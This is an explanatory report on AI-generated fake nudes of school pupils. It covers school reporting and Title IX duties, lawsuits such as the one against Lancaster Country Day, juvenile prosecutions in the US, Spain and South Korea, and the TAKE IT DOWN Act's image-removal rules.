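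The bill that legislators introduced in April closed both gaps. It added the crimes of sexual abuse of children and unlawful dissemination of intimate images to the list, and it created a separate duty to report whenever staff have reasonable cause to suspect "the existence of" CSAM or its AI-generated equivalent, whether or not a real victim is found. The new duty also covers real pictures that teenagers take of themselves. A girl who tells her counselor that a boyfriend has passed on her own photograph may therefore start a police referral that names her as the photograph's maker, and some girls will keep quiet to avoid it. Legislators accepted that risk to give staff certainty, which is understandable after Lancaster, but the risk falls on pupils who have done nothing to anyone else.

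A duty to report doesn't ensure that a school will act quickly. In the Council Rock district, north of Philadelphia, parents told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that administrators took five days to contact police about deepfakes in March 2025 and never notified the community, even after police charged two boys. Federal privacy law generally bars schools from releasing information in pupils' disciplinary records, but it lets principals tell parents that an incident has happened.

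### What Title IX requires

Reporting brings in the police, but the girl still has to attend school, possibly with the boy who made the picture. Title IX is the main federal law on the school's duties to her. It applies to every public school district, because they all take federal money, but only to private schools that do. The Fourth Circuit held in 2024 that tax-exempt status alone does not count as federal assistance.

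The regulations in force date from 2020. The Education Department replaced them in 2024 with broader ones, and its explanation of the new rules mentioned AI-generated intimate images. A federal judge in Kentucky struck down the 2024 rules in January 2025, which restored the 2020 regulations.

Under the 2020 rules, a school must respond once any employee knows of alleged sexual harassment, so a girl's report to a lunch supervisor is enough. The school's Title IX coordinator must promptly contact her and offer "supportive measures", such as counseling, more time for assignments or a change of classes, whether or not she files a complaint. If she or the coordinator files one, the school must notify the accused pupil in writing, gather evidence, and give both sides at least ten days to respond to it. Both then get at least ten more days with the investigator's report before a different person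 decides the case.

The school can't punish the accused pupil for the harassment until that process ends. It can remove him sooner if he poses an immediate threat to someone's physical health or safety, but a fake nude mostly threatens a girl's reputation and peace of mind, so a cautious school lawyer may advise against removing him. For at least three weeks, any timetable change is therefore most likely to be one the girl requested. Schools can keep the two apart without punishing him, for example by barring each from contacting the other.

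Many fakes never reach that stage, because the rules define peer harassment as conduct so "severe, pervasive, and objectively offensive" that it effectively denies a person equal access to education. A picture that one boy shows to two friends is offensive and may be severe, but a school could reasonably doubt that it is pervasive. The harassment must also happen where the school has substantial control over both the accused pupil and the setting. If a formal complaint fails either test, the school must dismiss it under Title IX, but it can still punish the pupil under its own code of conduct. The 2024 rules had softened both requirements.

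#### Suing a school

Victims can also sue their schools for damages over harassment by other pupils, as the Supreme Court ruled five to four in *Davis v. Monroe County Board of Education* (1999). The case concerned a fifth-grade girl in Georgia whose classmate had harassed her for months while her school did almost nothing. To win, a victim must show that the school actually knew of the harassment and responded with "deliberate indifference", meaning a response that was clearly unreasonable given what it knew. A slow or clumsy investigation usually does not make a school liable. The harassment must also meet the severe-and-pervasive test that the Education Department later copied into its rules.

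Courts disagree about what must happen after a school learns of harassment for the school to be liable. The Sixth Circuit requires further harassment that the school's inaction caused. The Fourth Circuit has held that one incident can be enough if the school's response leaves the victim shut out of her education. The difference matters for altered images because often a boy makes the picture once and others keep circulating it. A judge in the Sixth Circuit would have to decide whether each new viewing is further harassment or just a consequence of the original act.

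Victims who win may recover little under Title IX. In 2022 the Supreme Court ruled out damages for emotional distress under two similar antidiscrimination laws, and most judges who have considered the point have applied the ruling to Title IX. Distress is the main injury from a fake nude, so where the ruling applies, victims can recover only costs such as therapy bills or changing schools.

### The federal suit against Lancaster

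*Pa. School, AI Cos. Sued Over Deepfakes Of Female Students* (Varona, 2026) reports that girls shown in the Lancaster images and their parents sued the school in federal court on June 15, 2026. The case (5:26-cv-04120, Eastern District of Pennsylvania) now has 13 girls and 18 parents as plaintiffs. Their second amended complaint, filed on November 23 and summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Lancaster Country Day School Sued Over AI Deepfake Images of Students* (2026), also names the two boys, their parents and unidentified AI companies as defendants. The plaintiffs accuse the school of negligence, negligent infliction of emotional distress and violating Title IX. The two negligence claims matter because state law allows damages for distress.

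The complaint alleges that when parents asked why the school had not acted, an administrator told them "boys will be boys." It also accuses the school of discouraging pupils from talking to police and of withholding a yearbook from investigators. Bot Mutiny had seen no response from the school to the families' claims.

The school moved to dismiss the suit in July, arguing that it had neglected no legal duty. The motion addressed an earlier version of the complaint, so the school will probably have to renew the motion. Its strongest argument concerns the reporting law. The families allege that staff were mandated reporters who reported nothing, but the district attorney has already concluded that the law did not require a report. The families can still argue that the school was negligent because it has a general duty to protect its pupils. The district attorney's conclusion has no bearing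 on the Title IX claim, which depends on what the school knew and did.

The families' Title IX case looks fairly strong if they can prove their account. Responding to a specific accusation against a named suspect with one interview and no further questions is close to what "clearly unreasonable" means. The allegation that the boys continued for six months would also satisfy even the Sixth Circuit's rule, which does not bind a court in Pennsylvania. Loss of education is harder to show. One mother told AFP, in a report that Fortune (2025) carried, that her daughter found out about the pictures in the summer of 2024, so they could hardly have driven her out of class in January. The families would have to rely on what happened once the girls knew. Victims told the juvenile court of trouble with schoolwork and anxiety attacks, and one said that all of her friends had changed schools.

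The families must also show that Title IX applied to the school, a point a public school could not dispute. The complaint relies on E-Rate, a federal program that subsidizes schools' internet access, and on the Paycheck Protection Program, which made forgivable loans to employers during the pandemic. The loan program closed in 2021. If the school's loan had been forgiven before the 2023 tip, its lawyers can argue that any Title IX obligation that came with the loan had ended too, which would leave the families relying on E-Rate.

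Other victims are bringing similar suits against public districts. In October 2026 two former pupils of Syracuse High School in Utah sued the Davis School District (unrelated to the 1999 case) over real and fake nudes that boys had shared. They allege that the principal told one girl and her parents not to "ruin these boys' lives", according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *In a Utah high school, boys shared nude and fake photos* (2026). The Las Virgenes district in California faces a suit over AI nudes of a pupil, according to PetaPixel's *California School District Faces Lawsuit After Student Shares AI Nude Photos* (2025). A ruling on the merits in any of these suits would be among the first to apply *Davis* to AI images.

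### Punishing what pupils do at home

Pupils usually make these pictures at home, on their own phones. Administrators in the Philadelphia suburbs told the Inquirer that they have no role in criminal investigations and limited power over what pupils do off campus. They are right that they don't investigate crimes, though they can still call the police, and only partly right about the limits on their power off campus.

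The leading case is also from Pennsylvania. In *Mahanoy Area School District v. B.L.* (2021), a girl who had failed to make the varsity cheerleading squad posted a profane message on Snapchat from a convenience store on a Saturday. The school suspended her from the junior squad for a year, and the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 in her favor. Justice Breyer wrote that schools have less power over speech off campus, partly because parents are responsible for children there and partly because pupils might have nowhere to say something unpopular if schools could punish their speech at any hour. But he said schools may still have an interest in regulating some off-campus speech, including "serious or severe bullying or harassment targeting particular individuals".

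A fake nude of a named classmate fits that description far better than a complaint about cheerleading. The closest precedent is *Chen v. Albany Unified School District* (2022), in which the Ninth Circuit upheld a California school's punishment of two pupils over a private Instagram account with racist posts about classmates. The pupils had posted off campus and meant only a few friends to see the posts. The court reasoned that such posts were likely to reach the school, and they did. A boy who sends a fake to a group chat of classmates is in much the same position. If the image is lascivious enough to be child pornography, most courts would say that the First Amendment does not protect it.

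The hardest case for a school is an image that only its maker has seen. Because the image has not caused any disruption, it is unclear whether *Mahanoy* allows the school to discipline the student. State law can also limit discipline more than the Constitution does. In California, a district must show that an act was related to school activity or attendance before it can suspend or expel a student.

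These limits did not apply to Lancaster Country Day, a private school. The First Amendment restrains government, so *Mahanoy* binds only public schools. A private school's power over its pupils depends mainly on its contract with their families.

### Westfield, Beverly Hills and Lafourche Parish

The best-known early American case was at Westfield High School in New Jersey, where administrators learned in October 2023 that boys had made fake nudes of tenth-grade girls. The district said it investigated immediately, consulted the police and offered the class group counseling. The Lancaster school did less with a tip a few weeks later. But Francesca Mani, one of the Westfield girls, who was 14 and has since campaigned for new laws with her mother, said the school called the victims out of class over the loudspeaker. Her mother said an accused boy was suspended for a day or two.

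Beverly Hills responded differently. In February 2024, the district learned that pupils at one of its middle schools had made and shared fake nudes of 16 eighth-grade girls. Within about two weeks, the school board had approved the expulsion of five eighth graders, under agreements with their families. Those agreements probably explain the speed, since a contested expulsion requires a hearing and can take much longer. The girls no longer had to share a building with the five, but expulsion does not remove copies already in circulation, and the expelled pupils go to school somewhere else.

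The Associated Press reported that in August 2025 girls at a middle school in Lafourche Parish, Louisiana, told a guidance counselor that AI nudes of them were circulating. The pictures were on Snapchat, where messages disappear, and the adults who looked for them found nothing. The principal doubted that they existed. That afternoon one of the victims, a 13-year-old girl, saw a boy on the school bus showing one of the pictures to another pupil, and she hit him. The school expelled her for fighting, and she spent more than ten weeks in an alternative school. The sheriff's office later charged two boys under a new state law.

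A school may punish a harassed pupil for fighting, as long as the punishment is not retaliation for her complaint. The school in Lafourche failed before the fight. Under the 2020 rules, the counselor's knowledge counted as the school's, so its duty to offer the girls support had begun hours earlier. Support that day could have been as simple as a ride home. Adults doubted the girls because they could not find the picture, but they should have expected it to be missing from an app built to delete messages.

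The four schools faced similar incidents within two years of each other, but their responses ranged from expelling the pupils who made the images to expelling a victim. The schools differed in whether the adults who heard the first report believed it and passed it on. The number of girls and the severity of the pictures don't explain the difference, since Lancaster had by far the most victims and, for six months, the weakest response. Schools rarely discuss individual pupils, so these accounts come mostly from parties to a dispute, and the details of any one account may be unfair to the school.

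### How ready schools are

Surveys suggest that the Lancaster administrators' lack of preparation was not unusual. In October 2024 the RAND Corporation, a research institute, asked a national sample of principals about bullying with AI deepfakes. About 13% of them, and about a fifth of those in middle and high schools, had dealt with it in that school year or the one before. The question covered all kinds of deepfakes, so the share that had faced a fake nude was lower.

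CDT's 2024 survey also asked about 1,000 teachers of grades 6 to 12 how their schools respond to intimate images shared without consent. Of those who knew of a pupil caught sharing such a deepfake, 71% said the school had called in police, expelled the pupil or suspended them for more than three days. Only 5% of teachers said their school helped victims get the pictures taken down. Teachers may have underestimated this help, since they were reporting what they had heard and support for victims is usually confidential. Even so, the gap is large, and schools have much more experience of punishing pupils than of getting images removed from the internet.

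In 2025, Pfefferkorn and two Stanford colleagues published a study based on 52 interviews with educators, police, victims and others, and on documents from four public school districts. They found that most schools were not talking to pupils about nudify apps and that some had mishandled incidents involving them. They did not find that such incidents were overwhelmingly common in the schools they studied. The interviews help explain how schools' responses go wrong, but they can't show how often this happens, and the sample was not meant to represent the country.

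Victims also need help that schools don't provide. The PCAR coalition, which represents Pennsylvania's rape crisis centers, wants schools to have trained staff, clear reporting protocols and standing arrangements with police and local centers. Two advocates, Romeo and Knoll, describe children having to repeat their story to school officials, detectives and advocates. In Lancaster, detectives asked girls to identify their own faces in the pictures. Arrangements made in advance could reduce the number of interviews, but Romeo and Knoll say that cuts in federal money for crime victims are forcing centers to scale back.

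### State laws on school policies

A few states have begun to specify what school policies must contain. Tennessee and Ohio require districts to have a policy on AI. These laws are mainly about how teachers and pupils use AI for schoolwork, and a district can comply without mentioning fake nudes.

Illinois took a more direct route by amending its definition of cyberbullying to include, from the 2026–27 school year, posting or distributing a sexually explicit digital replica of a person. Schools' existing duties on bullying will then apply to these images. Illinois schools, including nonreligious private ones, must already have a policy that provides for telling the parents of pupils involved within 24 hours of learning of an incident and for trying to finish an investigation within ten school days. The new definition does not cover an image that its maker has not shared. But it would have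 covered the accusation in the Lancaster tip, and a school under the same rules would have had to tell at least one boy's parents in November 2023.

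## When the maker is a minor

Juvenile court judges are supposed to reform children as well as hold them responsible. But when a student makes a fake nude of a classmate, those judges mostly apply offenses that legislatures wrote with adults in mind.

### How a juvenile case runs

A case starts with a referral, usually from the police, though schools and parents can also make one. A probation officer or prosecutor reviews it and can drop it, offer diversion, or file a petition, the juvenile counterpart of a criminal charge. Diversion usually means classes, counseling or community service, and a child who completes the program has no finding against him. American juvenile courts handle roughly four in ten delinquency cases without a petition.

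If the child denies the petition, a judge holds a hearing. The Supreme Court has held that children have a right to a lawyer and to proof beyond a reasonable doubt, but not to a jury. A finding that the child committed the offense is called an adjudication. The judge then decides the disposition, the equivalent of a sentence. It can be probation, treatment, community service, payments to victims or, in serious cases, confinement in a juvenile facility. The minimum prison terms in adult statutes generally don't apply, and the court's authority over the child usually ends by 21.

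Nearly every state can try older teenagers as adults for serious felonies, and a pupil who has turned 18 is an adult from the start. Two boys in the same group chat, a few months apart in age, can therefore face very different penalties for the same picture. Federal prosecutors usually can't bring a juvenile case unless they certify that the state's courts or programs can't handle it, so a 14-year-old rarely faces the federal five-year minimum for distributing child pornography.

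Most states restrict access to juvenile hearings and records, with exceptions for serious charges. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the public could attend the recent hearings of the two Lancaster boys in Pennsylvania because the boys had admitted to what would be felonies for an adult. Authorities charged two juveniles in the Council Rock district with a lesser offense written for minors, and one in Radnor with harassment. Officials declined to discuss either case, citing confidentiality. As a result, the public learns most about the most serious cases and has little to compare them with.

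A child can often have a juvenile record erased. The judge told the Lancaster boys they could have theirs erased after two years if they stayed out of trouble, according to WHYY's *Pa. teens get probation after using AI to create fake nudes*. Adults convicted of federal child pornography offenses must register as sex offenders for at least 15 years. Federal standards require states to register a juvenile only if he was at least 14 and his offense was comparable to aggravated sexual abuse, which broadly means rape by force or sex with a young child. Faking a nude does not meet that standard, but states may set stricter rules. In 2014, Pennsylvania's highest court struck down the state's lifetime registration of juveniles.

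### Why the adult laws fit badly

Legislatures wrote child pornography laws in response to adults exploiting children. Whether a sexual picture is illegal depends mainly on the age of the person in it, and a 14-year-old's peers are all minors. Many states make allowances for sex between teenagers who are close in age, but few child pornography laws have a similar exception.

The boy's wrong is using a girl's likeness without her consent. Child pornography laws disregard consent, so they treat him much like a girl who willingly sends her boyfriend a sexual picture of herself. Laws against sharing intimate images without consent describe his conduct better.

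Iowa prosecutors charged three pupils in a case at Cascade High School with 196 counts each, according to a victim's parent whose account appears in KDST's *AI Photo Case Involving Cascade High School Students Adjudicated in Juvenile Court*. Each pupil faced four counts per victim, which implies 49 victims. One count was for causing a minor to engage in a sexual act, a class B felony that carries up to 25 years in prison for an adult. Two others, also felonies, were for promoting and possessing the images. The fourth, harassment, was the only one that describes what the girls went through and the only one that was not a felony. After a trial in juvenile court, prosecutors told the victims and parents the outcome, but the county attorney could not discuss it publicly.

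#### In re S.K.

Maryland's highest court decided in 2019 that the state's child pornography law can apply to a minor who makes an image of herself. In the 2016–17 school year, a 16-year-old girl, called S.K. in court papers, sent two friends a one-minute video of herself in a sexual act. The three had trusted one another to keep their messages private, according to the Maryland Court of Appeals, but after a falling-out the video spread to other pupils and reached the school's police officer. S.K. admitted sending it. A juvenile court found that she had distributed child pornography and displayed an obscene item to a minor, and put her on probation with electronic monitoring, according to Midpage's case summary (2019).

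An intermediate court affirmed the distribution finding in an opinion by Fader (2018). The highest court then upheld both findings in *In re S.K.* Judge Getty relied on the plain language of the statute, which punishes any "person" who distributes such material and makes no exception for a minor who is also its subject. Judge Michele Hotten dissented. The Kojo Nnamdi Show (2019), a Washington radio program, reported that the majority was uneasy enough to ask legislators to "address this contemporary issue".

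Critics objected that S.K. was the only child in the case, so the state was punishing her under a law meant to protect her. *From LOL to OMG* (2021), a law review comment, describes her as both the violator and the "violated". David Moon (2019), a member of the Maryland legislature, made the same objection and called for the law to be changed. Prosecutors in Minnesota also charged a 14-year-old girl with a felony over a picture of herself that a boy had passed around without her permission, according to Boing Boing's *Girl, 16 texts friends video of herself engaging in sex act* (2019).

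The critics' objection doesn't help a boy who fakes a nude of someone else, because he has a victim. Under the court's literal reading of "person", he, like S.K., could not claim an exemption as a minor. The objection is much stronger for a girl who puts her own photograph through a nudify app. Where the law covers altered images of any identifiable minor, a court that followed Maryland's reading could find that she made child pornography of herself.

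### What legislatures have chosen for minors

Over the past 15 years or so, many states have passed milder laws for teenagers who share nude pictures. Most predate nudify apps, and legislators wrote them chiefly for pictures that teenagers take of themselves.

| Approach | Law | What a minor faces | Whether it covers a fake nude of a classmate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education in place of a court case | New Jersey, 2A:4A-71.1 | Classes or counseling, if the court approves diversion and the maker and subject were both minors | Only if a court treats the fake as a "photograph" |
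| A lower grade of offense | Pennsylvania, 18 Pa.C.S. 6321 | A summary offense or a misdemeanor, depending on whose picture it is and whether the minor meant to cause distress | Yes, in practice, but not if it shows a sexual act |
| Family court | Vermont, 13 V.S.A. 2802b | For a first case, possible diversion, no child exploitation charge and no registration | No, it covers only images that minors send of themselves |
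| A citation | Florida, 847.0141 | For a first violation, eight hours of community service or a $60 penalty | Unclear |
| No special rule | Florida, 836.13 | The same felony as an adult, normally in juvenile court | Yes |

Under two Florida laws, a minor can be punished more harshly for sharing a fake nude than a real one. A 13-year-old who sends his friends a real nude of a classmate may have to pay $60, although prosecutors can bring other charges if he meant to hurt her. If he sends them a fake, he commits a third-degree felony, for which an adult can get five years in prison. A 2025 amendment also made it a third-degree felony to create the fake without the classmate's consent or to ask someone else for one, according to the Florida Senate. The offense applies to "a person," though legislators seem to have had adults in mind.

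Pennsylvania's law is closer to what happens in schools. It treats a minor who wants to torment someone more severely than one who doesn't, but makes neither a felon. Prosecutors don't have to use it, and they charged the Lancaster boys with felonies instead, perhaps partly because some images showed sexual activity, which the milder offense doesn't cover. The number of victims probably mattered too.

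England and Wales give the police more discretion. Since 2016, officers have been able to record that a pupil committed an offense but that formal action is not in the public interest. The pupil gets no conviction, though police can sometimes disclose the record when he later applies to work with children. This option is meant for pictures shared without malice or exploitation, so a boy who spreads a fake to humiliate a girl may not qualify.

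### How the cases have ended

The first publicly known arrests in the United States were in Florida. Administrators at a Miami school suspended two boys, aged 13 and 14, for ten days in December 2023 over fake nudes of classmates. Police arrested them on December 22, according to The Decoder, and charged them with third-degree felonies under the 2022 version of the altered-image law. The pictures showed boys and girls aged 12 and 13. WIRED obtained the arrest reports through a public records request, according to its article in the AI Incident Database. Its coverage stops at the charges, so it does not show how Florida courts punish such boys.

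A charge at that stage may lead to a much milder outcome. In another Florida case, which did not involve AI, police arrested three 13-year-olds who had allegedly run an Instagram account to solicit and post explicit photographs of other minors. Prosecutors sent them to a diversion program of therapy and community service that usually takes three to six months, according to KSL's *Juveniles to get therapy for child porn Instagram account*. In Washington State, police received a report about AI-generated nudes of Issaquah High School pupils but pressed no charges, according to a WIRED article that Red Sky Alliance reposted.

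The Lancaster case took far longer. The boys, who were 14 when they made the pictures, received probation 15 months after they were charged and more than two years after the first tip.

#### Almendralejo

The best-documented case is from Almendralejo, a town of about 30,000 people in southwestern Spain. In August and September 2023, boys there made fake nudes of 20 local girls aged 11 to 15 and shared them in two WhatsApp groups. On June 20, 2024, a juvenile judge in Badajoz found 15 minors responsible. It was an agreed judgment, so there was no contested trial, according to Sánchez Benítez (2025) in *¿Es posible sancionar penalmente en España la difusión de las deepfakes pornográficas?*.

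The judge found 20 offenses of distributing child pornography and 20 of degrading treatment, a Spanish crime against a person's "moral integrity". The second offense covers the humiliation that American child pornography laws leave out. Each boy got a year's probation, with classes on sex and relationships, responsible use of technology and equality between the sexes. The judge also ordered officials to wipe the boys' phones before returning them. She awarded no damages, and Sánchez Benítez does not know whether the girls' families waived them or chose to claim them separately.

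Spain's data-protection agency later fined one of the boys €2,000 for spreading the pictures, because a person's face is personal data. He admitted responsibility and paid promptly, which cut the fine to €1,200. The fine became public in the fall of 2025, two years after the events. Sánchez Benítez doubts the fine was lawful, because Spanish law forbids punishing someone twice for the same act on the same basis. The agency could answer that data protection and criminal law protect different interests, but the boy had already served his probation for spreading the same images.

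Fines and warnings make more sense for younger children, because Spanish juvenile courts have no criminal jurisdiction over anyone under 14. In a separate case, a mother complained to Spain's data protection agency in October 2023 about a manipulated picture of her daughter. Two years later the agency issued a formal warning to the boy who had spread it, who was 13 (AEPD, *Resolución de procedimiento de apercibimiento*). The warning carries no fine, but it puts on record that he broke the law.

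Spanish prosecutors have kept bringing such cases. In April 2026, ten boys in Valladolid were on trial for child pornography and moral harm over AI-generated nude images of classmates, according to the OECD's *Minors in Valladolid Tried for Using AI* (2026).

### South Korea's teenage suspects

South Korean police caught 573 people for deepfake sex crimes from January to November 2024, and 463 of them (81%) were teenagers, according to The Asia Business Daily's *4 out of 5 Suspects in 'Deepfake Sexual Crime' Are Teenagers*. That count of teenagers includes 94 children aged 10 to 13. South Korean courts can't convict children that young of a crime, though a family court can order measures such as counseling, probation or a stay in a juvenile facility.

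In the year to October 2025, teenagers were about 62% of deepfake suspects, or 895 people, according to The Korea Herald. In the year to October 2026 they were 59%, according to 김 (2026) in *아동 성착취물 2000개가 PC 안에…경찰, 사이버성폭력 사범 3430명 무더기 검거*. The number of teenagers caught nearly doubled between the first two periods, but their share fell after 2024 because police also caught many more adults, including people who had only bought fakes. One recent investigation led to 112 men who had sent a seller photographs of people they knew.

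These figures also cover more than pictures of classmates. The police count some cases of blackmail and deception as deepfake crimes, and one 15-year-old made 590 fake videos of female celebrities for his Telegram channels (Moon, 2025, *Cheap AI tools fuel teen-driven rise in deepfake sex crimes*).

A typical South Korean school case can move faster than the American ones. A high school student in South Chungcheong province allegedly made and distributed sexual deepfakes of three classmates in May 2026. By July 22, police had analyzed his phone and referred the case to prosecutors without detaining him, and a school violence committee had reportedly ordered him to change schools, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Teenager Referred to Prosecutors for Producing and Distributing Deepfake Sexual Crime Content* (2026).

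### Why young people make the images

Most of what is known about motives comes from people who deal with offenders after the fact. Cho Seung-no, who leads a cybercrime team in the Seoul police, told a forum in August 2026 that many young suspects treated the images as entertainment to share with friends and said they had not known it was a serious offense (The Korea Times, *As deepfake sex crimes surge, Korea's response struggles to keep pace*, 2026). Teenagers questioned by police have reason to make their motives sound innocent. A support center for victims has also described young people making deepfakes for entertainment (South China Morning Post, *In South Korea, digital sex crimes soar amid rise in AI*, 2025).

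South Korea's education ministry surveyed about 2,100 middle and high school pupils in late 2024. More than half thought people made deepfakes as a prank, and nearly as many mentioned sexual curiosity. About nine in ten said that making them was a crime. If the survey is accurate, most Korean teenagers know the rule, and the boys who make deepfakes underestimate either the harm or the chance that anyone will do something about it.

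Speakers at a November 2026 forum argued that preventing reoffending means correcting the belief that nobody suffers because the picture is fake, according to *가짜라 피해 없다?* (2026), an article in the Korean business newspaper 이데일리. In Thorn's 2025 survey in the United States, more than four in five young people thought deepfake nudes harm the person shown, and those who disagreed often said the images weren't real. A school lesson could plausibly change the belief that fake images are harmless. It would do less to stop a boy who knowingly sets out to hurt a girl, and nobody has measured how common such boys are.

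### Whether to charge them

Supporters of prosecution think that boys make these images partly because adults have let them. ReSET, a South Korean group that monitors online sexual abuse, told the Associated Press in 2024 that more boys were consuming deepfake pornography for fun because the authorities had ignored women's demands for stronger punishment (ABC News, *In South Korea, deepfake porn wrecks women's lives and deepens gender conflict*). Prosecution also shows the victim that what happened to her was a crime, which matters when her school may have treated it as a prank. Dozens of victims described the images' effects at the Lancaster hearing, according to Fortune, which they could not have done without a prosecution.

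Opponents acknowledge the harm but argue that a felony adjudication for child pornography is too heavy for something a boy did at 13 or 14, perhaps in an afternoon, and that it can follow him into job applications. The threat of one may also keep girls from reporting. A victim often knows the boy and may share friends with him, and she may want the pictures gone without wanting him arrested. A girl who has ever sent anyone a real sexual picture of herself also has reason to fear being charged, as S.K. was.

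The families in Almendralejo disagreed about the punishment. After the fine, The Irish Times (2025) quoted one father, whose daughter was 14 at the time of the pictures and has needed therapy since: "Destroying the mental health of my daughter has only cost them €1,200." Miriam Al Adib, a mother who brought the case to public attention, was satisfied with probation. "We didn't want blood, just justice," she said, adding that she would not want a son of hers to have such a sentence on his record. Their daughters had suffered the same offense in the same town, so a rule that assumes all victims want the same outcome will be wrong for some of them.

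#### What is known about deterrence

South Korea offers the closest thing to a test of harsher punishment, because it toughened its law in October 2024. Police recorded 1,176 deepfake sex crimes from January to October 2026, down 26% from the same months of 2025, and partly credited harsher punishment. The fall may well be real, because police also began more than three times as many undercover investigations in the latest crackdown as in the one before, which should have raised the count. But 2025 is a poor baseline because reports had jumped after the Telegram scandal of August 2024, when victims were unusually alert and police unusually active, so some decline was likely regardless of the law. The government also ran school programs over the same period, so the figures can't separate the effects of punishment and education.

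Long sentences may also do little to deter 14-year-olds. When the US Supreme Court abolished the death penalty for juveniles in *Roper v. Simmons* (2005), it reasoned that teenagers are impulsive, swayed by friends and less likely than adults to weigh the consequences. A boy who thinks a fake is a joke is not considering whether it is a misdemeanor or a felony. He might respond to a high chance of getting caught, and most of these boys are easy to catch because they show the pictures to people who know them.

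No published study has followed a group of boys who use nudify apps, and studies of reoffending mostly concern other crimes. Anthony Petrosino and colleagues pooled 29 controlled experiments in a 2010 review and found that sending young offenders through juvenile court did not reduce later offending, and tended to increase it, compared with diverting or releasing them. Michael Caldwell's 2016 review of more than 100 studies found that about 5% of juveniles with a sexual offense went on to commit another, but most of those studies were about physical abuse. South Korea's Justice Ministry (법무부, 2026) puts reoffending for all crimes among juveniles on probation at 12–13%, three times the adult rate.

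Sex-offender registration is the penalty with the strongest evidence against it. Elizabeth Letourneau and colleagues reported in 2018 that registered boys were about four times as likely to have recently attempted suicide as unregistered boys who had also committed sexual offenses. Her earlier work in South Carolina found no sign that registration made juveniles less likely to reoffend.

On this evidence, a consent-based offense with diversion for a first case is easier to defend than a child pornography felony. It still treats what the boy did as a crime, and it lets the court order counseling, repayment to the girl and no contact with her. The strongest objection is that diversion is private and quick, so a victim may never learn whether the boy faced any consequences. Legislators could partly address this by requiring prosecutors to tell her the terms and hear from her before agreeing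 to them.

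## Removing the images from platforms

The judge in Almendralejo had the boys' phones wiped, but that could not remove copies that other people had saved or posted. Usually only the company that hosts a copy can delete it. Elliston Berry, a Texas girl who has since campaigned for new laws, was 14 when a classmate posted fake nudes of her on Snapchat in October 2023. Her mother has said they stayed up for nearly nine months, until Senator Ted Cruz's office contacted the company.

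Companies seem to act faster when they have a legal duty to. In 2024 Li Qiwei and colleagues at the University of Michigan posted 50 AI-generated nudes of invented women on X. They reported half as copyright violations, which federal law gives platforms a strong reason to remove, and X took all 25 down within about a day. They reported the other half as nonconsensual nudity, which only X's own policy prohibited, and X had removed none after three weeks. The experiment covered one company and few images, but the gap is too wide to be chance.

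Cruz became the main sponsor of the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Section 3, in force since May 19, 2026, requires many online services to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person it shows. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces this requirement.

### Which services must comply

The U.S. Take It Down Act defines a covered platform as a website, app or online service that serves the public and "primarily provides a forum for user-generated content". A site that regularly publishes or hosts nonconsensual intimate images as part of its business also counts, regardless of who supplies the images. The Act exempts broadband providers, email, and sites that mostly carry material their owners choose, such as a newspaper site with a comment section.

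The TAKE IT DOWN Act does not exempt small companies. *May 19 Deadline for TAKE IT DOWN Act Compliance*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, notes that nonprofits must also comply, although the FTC normally has little power over them. Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan, in a guide for the International Association of Privacy Professionals, read the definition of a covered platform as applying to each service separately, so a company whose main business is something else may still have to comply for one product.

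Congress did not define "primarily". ZwillGen, a law firm that advises internet companies, warns in *TAKE IT DOWN Compliance* (2026) that the term could extend to collaboration tools and hosting services. The phrase "serves the public" probably excludes a message board that a school runs only for its own pupils, but it does not exclude the apps those pupils use at home.

### What makes a request valid

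A request must be in writing and include a signature, which can be electronic; enough information for the platform to find the picture; a short statement that the person shown believes in good faith that the picture is not consensual; and contact details. Someone else, such as a parent, may sign with the person's authority. The Act does not specify how to prove that authority, and it sets no minimum age for signing, so a 14-year-old could send the request herself.

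The removal duty in Section 3 is broader than the crimes in the same Act. A platform must remove an image whether or not the person who posted it meant any harm, and unlike the offenses involving adults, the duty has no exception for matters of public concern. The criminal offenses exclude images that are already child pornography, but the removal duty does not, so a parent doesn't have to work out whether a fake is "lascivious" before asking for its removal.

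Section 3 is less clear about crude fakes. The criminal provisions cover only fakes that are "indistinguishable" from authentic pictures, while the removal duty in Section 3 refers only to an "intimate visual depiction", which the FTC reads as covering images made or altered with AI. A platform could argue that a clumsy paste-up shows nobody's real body and so is not an intimate depiction of anyone. A girl's lawyer could answer that Congress left the "indistinguishable" test out of the removal duty. The dispute matters little in practice for a child's picture, because few companies would want to defend keeping it.

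The 48 hours start when the platform receives a "valid" request, and ZwillGen sees two ways to read that word. A request could be valid once it contains the four required items, or only if the picture really is a nonconsensual intimate image, in which case the platform must look into the facts first. The first reading is closer to the text, which lists what a request "shall include" and does not mention an inquiry. But the Act protects a platform from lawsuits over a removal only if it acted in good faith on facts that made unlawful publication "apparent", which suggests that someone should at least look at the picture.

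### Copies of the picture

Within the same 48 hours the platform must "make reasonable efforts to identify and remove any known identical copies". The phrase is awkward, since a company has no need to identify a copy it already knows about. Two legal summaries restate the duty differently, and both omit "identical". An earlier one, from the law firm ZwillGen, described a duty to remove any copies the platform can identify with reasonable efforts, while the National Law Review wrote of "any known copies". *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a guide from the law firm Orrick, lists the duty among the Act's unsettled points.

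The scope of the duty to remove identical copies depends on what "identical" means. An exact hash changes completely if someone alters a single pixel, so it finds only perfect duplicates. A perceptual hash stays similar when the picture does, so it can match a copy that someone has resized or compressed. Platforms often compress pictures when users upload them, so two posts that look the same may be different files. A platform therefore needs perceptual hashing if "identical" means identical to the eye, but many ordinary reposts fall outside the duty if it means the same file.

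The FTC has taken a fairly demanding view but has not settled the point. In its guide for businesses, it says that platforms "must find and remove" duplicates and that victims need not report each one. It only advises other measures, such as giving each request a tracking number and using hashes to stop a removed picture from reappearing. The Wiley alert notes that some of this goes beyond the statute's plain text. Ignoring the advice doesn't itself break the law, but it may make it harder for a company to persuade the FTC that its efforts were reasonable.

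### The older duty to report

The duty to report to the CyberTipline comes from a separate 2008 federal law, 18 U.S.C. 2258A. Online providers must report apparent child pornography as soon as reasonably possible after they learn of it. They must also preserve what they report, and the required period is now one year. A provider that knowingly and willfully fails to report can be fined up to $850,000 for a first failure if it has at least 100 million monthly users, and up to $600,000 if it is smaller.

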